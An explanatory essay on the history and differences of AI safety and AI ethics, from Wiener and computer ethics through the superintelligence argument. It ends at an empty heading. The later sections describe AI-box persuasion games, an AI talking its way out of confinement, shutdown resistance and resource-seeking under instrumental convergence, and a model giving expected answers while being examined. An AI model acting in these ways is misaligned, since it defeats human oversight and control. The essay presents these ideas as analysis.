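# Why AI safety and AI ethics became separate fields

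## What AI safety and AI ethics are, and whether they were ever one field

AI safety and AI ethics are two fields of research on how to prevent artificial intelligence from doing harm. AI safety studies how to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing accidents, helping people who want to do damage, or escaping human control. AI ethics studies the harm AI does to people and groups, for example through discrimination, surveillance or decisions that nobody has to justify, and who is responsible for it. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), both fields took on much of their formal shape from the mid-2010s, as organisations began to use AI systems. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh write that the fields differ in outlook, in that ethicists have long worked on injustice and tangible harm, while safety researchers mostly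 try to anticipate what more capable systems might do.

### One hiring system, two sets of questions

Suppose a company trains a model to screen job applications. It trains the model on ten years of applications and the company's decisions on them, so the model learns to give high scores to people who resemble those the company hired.

An AI ethicist would ask whether the model scores women below men with the same record, and whether anyone checked for this before the model was used on real applicants. A rejected applicant may have no way to learn the reason and nobody to complain to. The ethicist may also ask whether the company should rank people by software at all, and who had a say in that, which no test of the model can settle.

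An AI safety researcher would start with what the training rewards. The company wants people who will do the job well, but the model learned to find people similar to earlier hires, which is a different goal wherever those hires are a poor guide to who would do well. The researcher would also ask how the model handles an application unlike anything in its training data, and whether applicants can raise their scores by hiding text in a CV. Much of the researcher's interest, though, would be in far more capable systems. If a screening model's goal is slightly wrong, the company misses some good employees and some applicants lose out on a job. The same flaw might be impossible to correct in a far more capable system that could act by itself and conceal what it was doing.

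Both people have noticed that the model copies old decisions, but they explain it differently. According to Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, safety researchers typically see a badly specified objective, while ethicists typically see people and institutions passing on old inequalities through a machine. A better objective might satisfy the safety researcher, while the ethicist might leave the code alone and ask for outside oversight, or for applicants to have a part in the design.

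A few terms recur in both literatures. *Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers or users intend; the hiring model is misaligned in a small way. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a system that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, and a *superintelligence* would far exceed humans in nearly all of them. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. *Present harms* are harms caused by AI systems already in use. A *sociotechnical* view treats a technology and the people, institutions and rules around it as one system. In the hiring example, that system is the model, the recruiter who trusts its scores, and the law on discrimination.

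Many writers call AI ethics "near-term" and AI safety "long-term". In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) wants to drop these terms. He places himself mostly on the safety side and considers a focus on existential risk its main feature, but he no longer thinks that risk is distant. In 2020 the most ambitious forecast of transformative AI had a median about three decades away. By 2024 many estimates had fallen below ten years, so calling an event that may happen this decade "long-term" confuses people.

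### How wide is "AI safety"?

People in the field disagree about what AI safety covers, and whether AI ethics falls outside it depends on the definition. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini begin with the simplest definition, which they call the Safety Conception. It holds that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. By this definition, a study of bias in a hiring model is as much AI safety research as a study of whether a future system might deceive its developers.

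Many safety researchers would probably agree with this if asked. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that set an early technical agenda, covers unintended and harmful behaviour in real-world systems, not only disasters. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that researchers often use the term more narrowly than they define it. They draw on the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a group's *manifest* concept, which its members believe they apply, and its *operative* concept, which actually determines what they count as a case. Their evidence comes from the field's descriptions of itself. The stated reason for the Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss their work, is that misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. A 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues defines "The AI Safety Problem" as the threat that humanity will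 not survive or will be permanently disempowered. Wikipedia's article defines the field by accidents, misuse and other harm, then adds that existential risk is its particular concern.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this narrower usage the Catastrophic Conception and believe it is as old as the phrase "AI safety". Their quotations show that prominent people and organisations talk this way, but not how many researchers do.

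Another view, the Engineering Conception, is that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that prevents accidents in aircraft, medical devices and industrial plants. This has some appeal as common ground, and Laura Weidinger and colleagues proposed something similar in 2023 to coordinate the ethics and safety communities. However, it would exclude research that uses no engineering methods, including the philosophical arguments about why an intelligent machine might seek power, which it would be odd to leave out of AI safety.

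Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for the broad definition on two grounds. The first is that the work is already coherent as a field. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and the methods do not depend on the size of the harm. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb instructions because of what was in its training text. The second ground is practical. They compare a research community that ranks projects purely by how much harm each should prevent with one that gives priority only to work on catastrophe and one that gives priority only to engineering. The last two push some useful projects down the list before anyone has weighed them. In reply to the worry that work on catastrophic risk would suffer under the broad definition, Harding and Kirk-Giannini say it would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if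 it deserved to, though they suspect it would not.

The practical argument is weaker than it looks, because the unrestricted community does best only by being described as already good at judging which projects prevent the most harm. The two fields disagree about how to weigh a documented injustice against an uncertain catastrophe, and sharing a name would not settle that disagreement.

The broad definition also doesn't cover all of AI ethics, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out. Some of AI ethics concerns power and legitimacy, or justice for people a system has already harmed. For example, the company may owe the rejected applicant an explanation and a chance to contest the decision, whether or not these prevent any later harm. The fields still overlap heavily on this definition, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the overlap is large enough that AI companies should give up separate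 "ethics" and "safety" teams, and researchers on social and catastrophic harms should publish in the same places.

### Norbert Wiener and the two worries

Norbert Wiener held the concerns of both fields long before either had a name. He was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In his 1960 *Science* article, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener disputed the belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what people have put into it. His counterexample was checkers programs that adjusted their own strategy and, after ten to twenty hours of play and training, could beat the people who had programmed them.

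Wiener argued that a machine that works much faster than people think may finish a task before anyone understands how it did it, and a person who cannot follow the machine does not know when to switch it off. He compared this to a patient whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are. When people lack the information to intervene, the outcome depends on the original instruction, so we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt making bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. His more serious example was a machine that learns strategy from war games. If the rules for winning the game do not match what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national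 survival.

Eleven years earlier, in 1949, Wiener told Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers, in a letter that he had refused to advise an industrial corporation on automatic control. He expected cheap computing machines to lead to "the factory without employees", causing disastrous unemployment under the existing industrial order. He guessed that the crisis would come within ten to twenty years, or two if war broke out. He offered to support the union whether it took part in making the machines and secured the profits for labour or tried to suppress the idea. His 1950 book, *The Human Use of Human Beings*, forecast an abrupt end to the demand for purely repetitive factory work.

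Little came of the appeal. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, which checks his forecast in retrospect, finds that more than a million American factory workers lost their jobs in the first wave of automation, but that over longer periods unemployment rose far less than he had feared.

He compares the machine to a slave in both texts, but gives different warnings. In 1949 the machine is a slave whose unpaid labour worsens conditions for everyone who competes with it. In 1960 it is the clever Greek slave of a dull Roman master, who ends up running the household because complete obedience and complete intelligence do not go together. Much of the later distance between AI ethics and AI safety is already present in this contrast between what the owners of machines do to other people and what machines do to their owners.

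People in both fields have since claimed Wiener as a forerunner. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and a leading advocate of alignment research, quotes the sentence about purpose in an essay for OpenMind as a statement of the alignment problem. He also put it under the heading "Value misalignment" in slides on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation. *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the overlap with the forum's own discussions of AI risk as a striking find. In ethics, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics* names Wiener as the founder of the subject. According to the same entry, he apparently did not think he was creating a branch of ethics, and Walter Maner, the philosopher who named "computer ethics" in 1976, did not know of Wiener's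 work on it. People in both fields seem to have discovered his work at least partly after the fields had begun, so it is poor evidence that the two share an origin.

### A split, or two fields from the start

In August 2022 Vox described AI ethics and AI alignment as two camps that "sometimes stridently dislike each other" even though they often work on similar problems. Research into the inner workings of a model, for example, helps to detect both deception and discrimination. The article called alignment the problem of AI bias on a terrifyingly larger scale. It contrasted the quarrel with climate science, where people who study today's heat waves do not condemn those who model worst-case futures. It attributed the hostility to people seeing other projects as a threat when attention and money seem scarce.

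That November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson told an audience in Texas, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, that when he took leave to work at OpenAI he had to learn that AI safety and AI ethics were "two communities that despise each other". He compared them to the People's Front of Judea and the Judean People's Front, rival factions in a Monty Python film that have a common enemy and nearly identical names. The joke works only if the two sides want roughly the same thing. Häggström retells it and finds it too pointed, but truer than one might wish.

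Häggström also renames one of the feuding communities. Aaronson called them AI ethics and AI alignment and used "AI safety" as his heading for the whole area, whereas Häggström calls them AI ethics and AI safety. Such shifts in meaning are common. *Thoughts on AI safety* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, lists AI ethics among the subfields of AI safety. The meaning of "alignment" has also broadened. Vox used it for one of the two camps, and by 2025 Roytburg and Miller were using it for the goal of both. Some of the disagreement over whether safety and ethics belong together is about which of these meanings a speaker has in mind.

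The linguist Emily Bender rejected the idea of a split altogether in *Talking about a ‘schism’ is ahistorical*, published in July 2023, a few months after an open letter calling for a pause in AI development had sharpened the quarrel. A schism is a break in something that used to be whole, and she objects that AI safety and AI ethics never were a whole.

She has the better case on the history. Showing a schism would require a conference, journal or circle of researchers that once did both kinds of work and later divided, and the Vox article doesn't identify one. Roytburg and Miller do use the word "schism", but they trace the fields to different origins. They trace safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and science and technology studies (the academic study of how societies and technologies shape each other).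 Their finding that over 80 per cent of collaborations stay inside one field covers papers from 2020 to 2025, so it measures recent separation and can't show that the fields were once united. The Vox article is still right that the two fields study many of the same systems and some of the same faults, which large language models have made harder to overlook. But the comparison with climate science fails, because climate researchers who disagree about emphasis still come from one science.

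### Timeline

- **1960:** Wiener publishes his warning about the purpose put into a machine.
- **1976:** Maner proposes "computer ethics" as a new branch of applied ethics.
- **2014:** Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* sets out the case that advanced AI could be an existential risk.
- **2016:** *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turns part of that concern into an agenda for machine-learning research.
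- **2018:** The first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency publishes its proceedings.
- **2022:** Vox describes two hostile camps, and Aaronson makes his joke.
- **2023:** Two open letters in the spring bring existential risk into the headlines. In July Bender objects to the word "schism".
- **2025:** Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for a definition of AI safety that includes social harms, and Roytburg and Miller measure how rarely researchers in the two fields write together.
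- **2026:** Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh name the "responsible AI divide" and recommend that the fields work on shared problems.

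## What AI ethics took from technology ethics and science and technology studies

Researchers in AI ethics usually take the sociotechnical view, studying a system as it is used within an institution rather than the model alone. They took this approach from older work on computers and technology, including studies of bridges and photocopiers. AI safety mostly drew on other work. In *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) compare AI safety with two neighbouring subfields, including research on fairness in machine learning, and write that the three "lack a common origin", which fits Bender's objection to the word "schism".

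### Computer ethics

In the mid-1980s, computer ethics was largely a matter of rules for computer professionals. Joho the Blog's *Computer Ethics 1985* (2020) describes a collection of essays edited by Deborah Johnson and John Snapper. The collection's first part has eight pieces on codes of conduct, six of which just present the codes of computing associations, and its second part is mostly about liability. Only the philosopher James Moor's essay, "Are There Decisions Computers Should Not Make?", had a wider scope.

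Moor's *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985) gave the subject a wider definition. He starts from the "logical malleability" of computers, meaning that people can shape them to do any activity they can describe as inputs, outputs and logical steps. He therefore expects computers to spread almost everywhere and give people options they never had. Often no rule covers a new option, or the existing rule fits badly. Moor calls this a *policy vacuum*, and he thinks a central task of computer ethics is to fill it.

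Applying an ethical theory is usually not enough, because people may not yet understand what they are making a rule about. Suppose a legislature wants to protect computer programs from copying. Copyright traditionally protects the expression of an idea, and patents protect processes. If a program is more like an algorithm, perhaps nobody can own it. The legislature has to decide what a program is before it can write the policy. Stealing office computers raises no such problem, since everyone knows what theft is. Brey (2000) later argued that much research in computer ethics is descriptive work of this kind, which sets out how things are rather than how they ought to be.

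Moor also expected computers to change the institutions that adopted them. In the 1984 presidential election, American television networks used computers to project the winner while people in more than half the states were still voting. This changed the question from how efficiently computers counted votes in a fair election to what a fair election was, which nobody could answer by examining the computer.

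Moor's other argument concerns what computer users cannot see. A bank programmer could pay himself the fractions of a cent left over from interest calculations because customers saw only the result. Programs can also contain assumptions that nobody chose. Operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant trained on a simulator that could produce dependent malfunctions but not several independent ones at once, which is what they faced in the real accident. Some calculations are also too large for anyone to check, so Moor asked how far the military should trust computers in decisions about launching nuclear weapons. He did not think the answer was obvious, since people deciding without computers might do even worse.

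Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements back into questions. He was dismayed that some psychiatrists saw it as a step towards automated therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that there are tasks computers ought not to do, whether or not they can do them. The AI researcher John McCarthy had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum thought this was the wrong question, because a program might reach the same verdicts as a judge, but the defendant would still not have been before another human being. He also wanted people to avoid applications with irreversible effects that they could not fully foresee, such as speech recognition, which he expected governments to use to listen to telephone calls.

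Weizenbaum gives little help to someone choosing between a careless or prejudiced human judge and a decent program. But people in AI ethics still ask his question of whether to use a computer at all. Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, note that fairness researchers have become more open to discussing cases where they do not want a technical solution, such as police use of facial recognition.

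### Winner and the Long Island bridges

Science and technology studies added an argument about power. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner criticized the common advice that what matters is the social or economic system around a technology, not the technology itself. He thought the advice was a useful corrective, but that people who followed it too closely stopped looking at the technology.

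Winner held that artefacts can be political in two senses. Sometimes a particular design settles a dispute or favours one group, although another design would have done the same job. In other cases the technology itself requires a certain political arrangement, or at least fits it much better than the alternatives. The atomic bomb is his clearest example of the second sense, because a country that has one needs a strict chain of command to control it, whatever its other politics.

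His most famous example of a design that favours one group is the roughly two hundred low overpasses on Long Island. Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's road and park building from the 1920s to the 1970s, supposedly built them too low for buses. People who owned cars could drive to the new park at Jones Beach, but poor and black New Yorkers who depended on buses could not get there.

Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, found that Caro had based it on two interviews, one with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, and one with Lee Koppelman, a regional planner who had measured a bridge at eleven feet and inferred the reason himself. Joerges found no earlier source for the motive. He also pointed out that parkways across the United States, with one exception near Washington, excluded buses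 and lorries anyway, and that a railway and many ordinary roads crossed Long Island. Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper replied in the same issue of the journal and printed a bus timetable as evidence against the story.

Later measurements partly support Caro. Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* reports that the planning historian Thomas Campanella compared 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period, and found that clearances on Moses's road were substantially lower. This is better evidence than the interviews because it does not depend on memory, but it cannot establish why Moses built low. The ban on buses does not establish his motive either. A later government could repeal a ban much more easily than it could raise two hundred bridges, so someone who wanted to keep buses out permanently might have wanted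 both a ban and low bridges.

In the preface to the second edition of *The whale and the reactor*, Winner (2020) retells the story of the bridges, but places them over the Long Island Expressway rather than the parkways in Caro's account. He adds that the example can inspire a search for other political artefacts, whatever readers think of it. *Langdon Winner. 'Do Artifacts Have Politics?'* (2023), a university web page, still presents the exclusion as fact.

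AI ethics doesn't need the bridges example, because another of Winner's examples shows that a technology can harm people even if nobody intends it to. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that only large farms could afford. The number of growers fell from about four thousand in the early 1960s to about six hundred in 1973, and thousands of farm workers lost their jobs.

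The dispute also improves on the original lesson by showing why studying the bridges alone is not enough. Joerges quotes a 1951 report in which Moses wrote that an 80-cent fare each way was keeping people from the beaches and sending low-income families to crowded Coney Island. Moses had also vetoed a railway branch to Jones Beach. If poor families stayed away, the likely causes include the fare, the missing railway, the rule against buses and the height of the bridges.

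### Suchman and the photocopier

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, reached a similar conclusion on a much smaller scale. For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she filmed pairs of people trying to use a photocopier with a built-in help system. The designers had written the help as a plan, a sequence of steps for each copying job. The machine inferred the users' progress from events such as button presses and displayed the next instruction.

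But the machine had no access to most of what the users were doing. They talked to each other, looked puzzled and tried things for reasons that were not in the plan. When one of these attempts happened to match an expected step, the machine continued as normal, and the users took its response as confirmation that they had understood. The trouble arose because the machine could not detect what the users meant by their actions.

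Suchman concluded that plans do not determine what people do. A canoeist may plan a route down some rapids but has to respond to the current once in the water. Many AI safeguards likewise do not determine what people do. A company may require a recruiter to review every score from its hiring model, and a researcher following Suchman would want to see whether the recruiter has time to disagree with any of them.

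Computer ethics has adopted some ideas from science and technology studies. *Introduction to Sociotechnical Computer Ethics*, a textbook chapter, begins with Moor's policy vacuums. It then updates his account with a "sociotechnical systems perspective", which rejects the idea that technology develops by its own logic and simply acts on society.

### Three kinds of bias in an airline booking system

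In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum turned these concerns into a method for examining software. They call a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against certain people or groups in favour of others. A random error that harms someone is not bias, because it is not systematic. A credit program that turns down people who repeatedly fail to pay their debts is not biased either, because that is a reasonable ground for refusal.

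They distinguish three kinds by where the bias comes from:

- *Pre-existing bias* comes from institutions, practices or attitudes that were there before the system.
- *Technical bias* comes from the limits of the technology or from technical decisions.
- *Emergent bias* appears only in use, when the users or their circumstances no longer match the design.

Their main example is the software that travel agents used in the 1980s to find flights. American Airlines owned one such system, Sabre, and United owned another, Apollo. Moor had already used Sabre in 1985 as an example of values hidden in a program. Sabre sometimes suggested an American Airlines flight when a better one was available, and a competitor, Braniff, sued.

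If the airline's managers told the programmers to list the airline's own seats first, the bias would be pre-existing, because the preference comes from the company and the software only implements it. Removing the bias would mean changing what the company wants or having a regulator forbid the practice.

Even if the managers want to be fair, a screen has room for only a few flights. Travel agents booked about 90 per cent of tickets from the first screen. The programmers have to put some flights first, and if their ranking regularly pushes the same airlines to later screens, the system has a technical bias. A larger screen or a different ranking might fix it.

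Friedman and Nissenbaum illustrate emergent bias with a system that serves only domestic airlines and favors journeys on a single carrier, which they assume is fair to all of those airlines. Then foreign airlines join. When a passenger flies from Phoenix to London through New York, the system ranks American Airlines' transatlantic flight above the British one because American also flies the first leg. The passenger has to change planes either way, but the foreign airline loses bookings because it has few or no routes inside the United States. The code has not changed, and a test of it before the foreign airlines joined would have found nothing wrong.

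The typology is more useful for identifying causes than for measuring them. It gives no way to decide how much disadvantage is too much, and real cases often mix the categories. Whoever applies the definition must also decide what counts as "unfairly", which is the hardest judgement. Later researchers tried to make parts of that judgement exact with fairness metrics. Dean and colleagues describe fairness research as translating standards that institutions already rely on into a form an algorithm can use.

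### Machine ethics

In the 2000s, some philosophers and computer scientists asked instead how to build a machine that makes moral decisions. *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (Moor, 2006) sorted machines into four levels. An ethical-impact agent has consequences that matter morally, as almost any useful machine does. An implicit ethical agent has safety built into its design, like an autopilot. An explicit ethical agent represents moral principles and reasons with them, and a full ethical agent would also have something like human consciousness. The hiring model is on the lowest level, while machine ethics was mainly an attempt to build explicit agents.

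Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, built small programs, including one that advised on what a health worker should do when a patient refuses treatment. The Andersons described cases by how far each option satisfied or violated the duties to avoid harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy. The program learned a general rule from ethicists' answers to some of these cases. The rule was that the worker should challenge the refusal if the patient's decision was not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause harm or forgo a great benefit.

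In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen compared two ways of doing this on a larger scale. Programmers can write a moral theory into the machine, but they must make it precise enough to compute and decide what happens when its principles conflict. They can also let the machine learn from experience or examples, but then they may not know exactly what it has learned. Wallach and Allen expected that builders would need to combine the two.

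Alignment researchers later met much the same difficulty with the reward function, the rule that scores an AI agent's behaviour and so determines what the agent is trained to maximise. Andrus and colleagues describe AI safety as trying to align systems with the rewards people intend instead of the ones they specify, because people find it hard to state all the norms behind their own goals. One response is to have the machine infer those goals from human behaviour. Alignment researchers' question about what should go on inside the machine is therefore close to the one in machine ethics, and to the one behind Eliezer Yudkowsky's early proposals for "Friendly AI". But the aims differ, because a machine could pursue its user's goals perfectly and help him commit fraud, which would count as a failure in machine ethics.

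Later AI ethics mostly left this question alone, probably for two reasons. First, the systems doing harm ranked job applicants or scored defendants, and their critics wanted employers or courts to change their practices. Giving the software a moral theory would not have helped those critics much. Second, there was a worry that if people treated the software as the one that decides, a company could more easily avoid answering for the decision. Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents, since the intentions they carry out come from their designers and users.

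Wallach came to treat these as different subjects. In Carnegie Council's *Silicon Valley is knowingly violating ethical AI principles* (2023), he sorted worries about AI into social justice, threats to human existence, and machines in decision-making roles, whose main examples were self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. He was sympathetic to all three, but was a "friendly skeptic" about the more futuristic claims.

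### Systems that do not exist yet

Researchers with this training are good at finding unintended harm that testing the model alone would not reveal. Examples include the emergent bias in the booking system and the harm that could result if a recruiter approved every score without reading it.

But researchers can use these methods only when they have something to study. Suchman filmed people using a photocopier. Friedman and Nissenbaum advised designers to anticipate the contexts in which people would use a system, which is feasible for booking software and much harder for a system that might do almost any kind of work. If nobody has built the system, there are no users to observe and no institution to hold responsible. Researchers who learned to work from cases are likely to find claims about such a system speculative, and the bridges give them some reason for caution, because scholars still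 disagree about the purpose and effect of structures that anyone can measure.

The older writers also considered future machines. Moor worried about supercomputers whose calculations no human could follow, and Weizenbaum's warning about irreversible effects only makes sense before people have built a technology. Winner's argument about the atomic bomb is partly about which technologies a society should accept at all. The anthology *Computer Ethics* reprints Wiener's 1960 article on the purposes we put into machines alongside work by Weizenbaum and Moor. The tradition had ways to think about future systems, but AI ethics drew more on its ideas about institutions and present harms.

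AI safety has roughly the opposite problem. Andrus and colleagues write that its researchers forecast AI's capabilities over long periods but pay little attention to history and seldom examine their own assumptions. They would like the field to spend less time on thought experiments about paperclip-maximising robots and more on comparing ways a society might actually use AI.

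## How the argument about human extinction produced AI safety

AI safety started with an argument about a machine that nobody had built. The British statistician I. J. Good made the argument's central claim in the 1960s. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

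Much of the later field is about that proviso, but Good worried more about not having the machine. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) begins by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

### Vinge and the mailing lists

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought Good had not taken his argument far enough. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge argued that the kind of machine Good described would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits, and he named human extinction as one possible outcome. He called the arrival of superhuman intelligence "the Singularity" and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

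Vinge didn't believe anyone could keep the machine under control. If its makers locked it up and it thought a million times faster than they did, it would have years to come up with helpful advice that would also set it free. Built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competitors would prefer the unrestricted version. He thought a ban would only ensure that somebody else got the technology first. In his view, people could still have some influence over how the Singularity began, and a reader could easily conclude that someone well-meaning should build the machine first.

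Eliezer Yudkowsky later tested the idea of imprisoning an AI in a role-playing game. He played the AI, and a volunteer played the guard. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists three games between 2002 and 2005, and the guard let him out each time. With only three volunteers, the games show little more than that some people can talk others into letting them out.

Vinge's readers argued about his forecast on the mailing lists of transhumanists, who want people to use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing. On one of these, the Extropians list, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated it with Vinge. Yudkowsky took part, and Nick Bostrom's ideas also came up. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out that human progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while brains stayed the same speed, and that computers had since become far faster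 without raising the rate of progress much. He estimated that even if computers came to dominate the economy, it might double every two years, which was perhaps too slow for Vinge's scenario. Hal Finney replied that the world might not yet have enough computing power for the effect to appear. Vinge ranked a very rapid takeoff first among the possible outcomes. He ranked no Singularity at all second, because programmers might never learn to manage the complexity of the software.

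### An institute founded to build superintelligence

In July 2000 Yudkowsky, who was twenty, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with Brian and Sabine Atkins. They set out to build superintelligence rather than to prevent or slow it. A 2001 announcement, reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, gives the institute's long-term purpose as designing and teaching the "seed AI" that would become the first transhuman artificial intelligence. The founders had assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality, so delay would mean going longer without a wiser and kinder mind.

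*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) already treated it as an open question whether a transhuman mind would be benevolent, and described a design for a benevolent one, which Yudkowsky called "Friendly AI". He had not yet given up his plan to build one. He later wrote in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) that he had noticed the problem but had not believed he could fail, like a teenager who knows about car accidents but does not wear a seat belt.

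He dates the change to late 2002, when he reviewed his 1997 proposals and concluded that, if they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have been fatal. He decided that he should not start writing code until he positively knew it was safe. In the comments, Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race. Another reader replied that there was no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner.

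Yudkowsky himself gave the account of the change of mind six years afterwards, but the 2001 announcement confirms that the institute had meant to build the machine. Until 2006, its tax filings described its mission as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The *Timeline of AI safety* gives the later mission as reducing the risk from unfriendly AI. By 2024 the institute had gone further, writing that an extinction-level catastrophe is extremely likely unless governments agree to suspend frontier AI research (MIRI, 2024).

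### The argument, premise by premise

For years, anyone who wanted to check the argument had to assemble it from scattered essays. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel complained about this in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010) and wrote out a version himself. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) put the argument in one place. The argument's four main premises are about how fast machines improve, what goals they can have, what those goals lead them to do, and how well people can choose the goals.

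In Bostrom's model, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort and skill that go into improving it, divided by its "recalcitrance", meaning how hard the next improvement is. Once the system does most of this work itself, the effort and skill rise with its intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, but only at a constant rate if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. Good's argument establishes that a clever machine can work on its successor, but not how hard that work will be.

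Hanson has been the main critic of this premise. In 1998 he thought progress in AI depended on many small insights that take years to accumulate, whereas Yudkowsky expected a few big ones. In a longer online debate in late 2008, Hanson expected improvements to come from many firms and spread between them, so no single system would get far ahead of the rest of the economy. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had needed only modest changes to a chimpanzee-like brain to produce a species that dominates the planet. Neither argument settles how hard it is to make machines more intelligent. If Hanson is right, machines might still eventually outperform the people who supervise them, but those people would have more time to notice and fix mistakes.

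In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argues that intelligence would not necessarily make machines kind, so an intelligence explosion could still be harmful. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. Some philosophers object that a truly rational agent would recognise what is right and do it, so a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be good. Bostrom replies that a machine could lack this richer kind of rationality and still plan better than people, which would be enough to make it dangerous.

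That answer seems right, but the thesis is only about which minds are possible. In Goertzel's version of the argument, the superhuman system is one of the vast majority of possible minds whose values would not fit with human ones. But engineers try to build a mind that does what they want rather than picking one at random, so the argument also has to explain why they would fail.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a machine with a harmless-sounding goal could still hurt people. He imagined a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Unless its designers take special precautions, the robot will resist anyone who tries to turn it off, because it wins no games when it is off. It will try to get more computing power, because that would improve its play. It will also protect its goal, because it would play less chess if it had a different one.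 Bostrom generalised this into *instrumental convergence*, the idea that, for a wide range of final goals, an agent does better if it survives, keeps its goal, becomes more capable and acquires resources. People are an obstacle to such a machine even if it is not hostile to them, because they might switch it off and they use resources it could use.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador objected in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that animals want to survive and dominate because they evolved that way, and machines have no such history. Stuart Russell replies that a robot needs no survival instinct to protect itself, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. That answers the point about evolution, but a robot that only has to fetch coffee would gain little by seizing resources. The premise that machines would seek survival and power is most convincing for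 those that pursue large goals over long periods with few limits on their methods. We can't predict from a theory of rational agents whether people will build many such machines, because that depends on what companies and governments do.

The last premise is that people don't know how to give a machine the right goal. In one of Bostrom's examples, someone tells a superintelligence to make people smile, and it paralyses their faces into permanent grins. Bostrom argues that it might understand that nobody meant this and do it anyway, because its goal is the one its programmers actually gave it.

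A better objection is that a machine can learn what people want from examples, so nobody has to write the goal down. But the machine may learn a different goal that fits the same examples, as the hiring model did when it learned to look for people who resembled earlier hires, so someone has to check which goal it learned. This is harder to check in a machine that understands it is being examined and has a reason to give the expected answers than in a hiring model.

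Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman, editors of *The New Atlantis*, thought that no amount of engineering could guarantee friendliness, because people do not agree on how to value different outcomes. Yudkowsky had proposed a way around this disagreement in 2004, called *coherent extrapolated volition*. The machine would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and act on the wishes that converged. The proposal assumes that enough wishes would converge, and it leaves the programmers to decide how to extrapolate them. An AI ethicist would question their authority to make that decision.

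Goertzel agreed that the conclusion made sense if one accepted the premises, but he rejected them. Someone can doubt the premises and still be worried. A person who gave each of the four an even chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would put the chance that all four are true at about 6 per cent. How much effort that chance justifies depends on how bad extinction would be.

### What a tiny reduction in risk is worth

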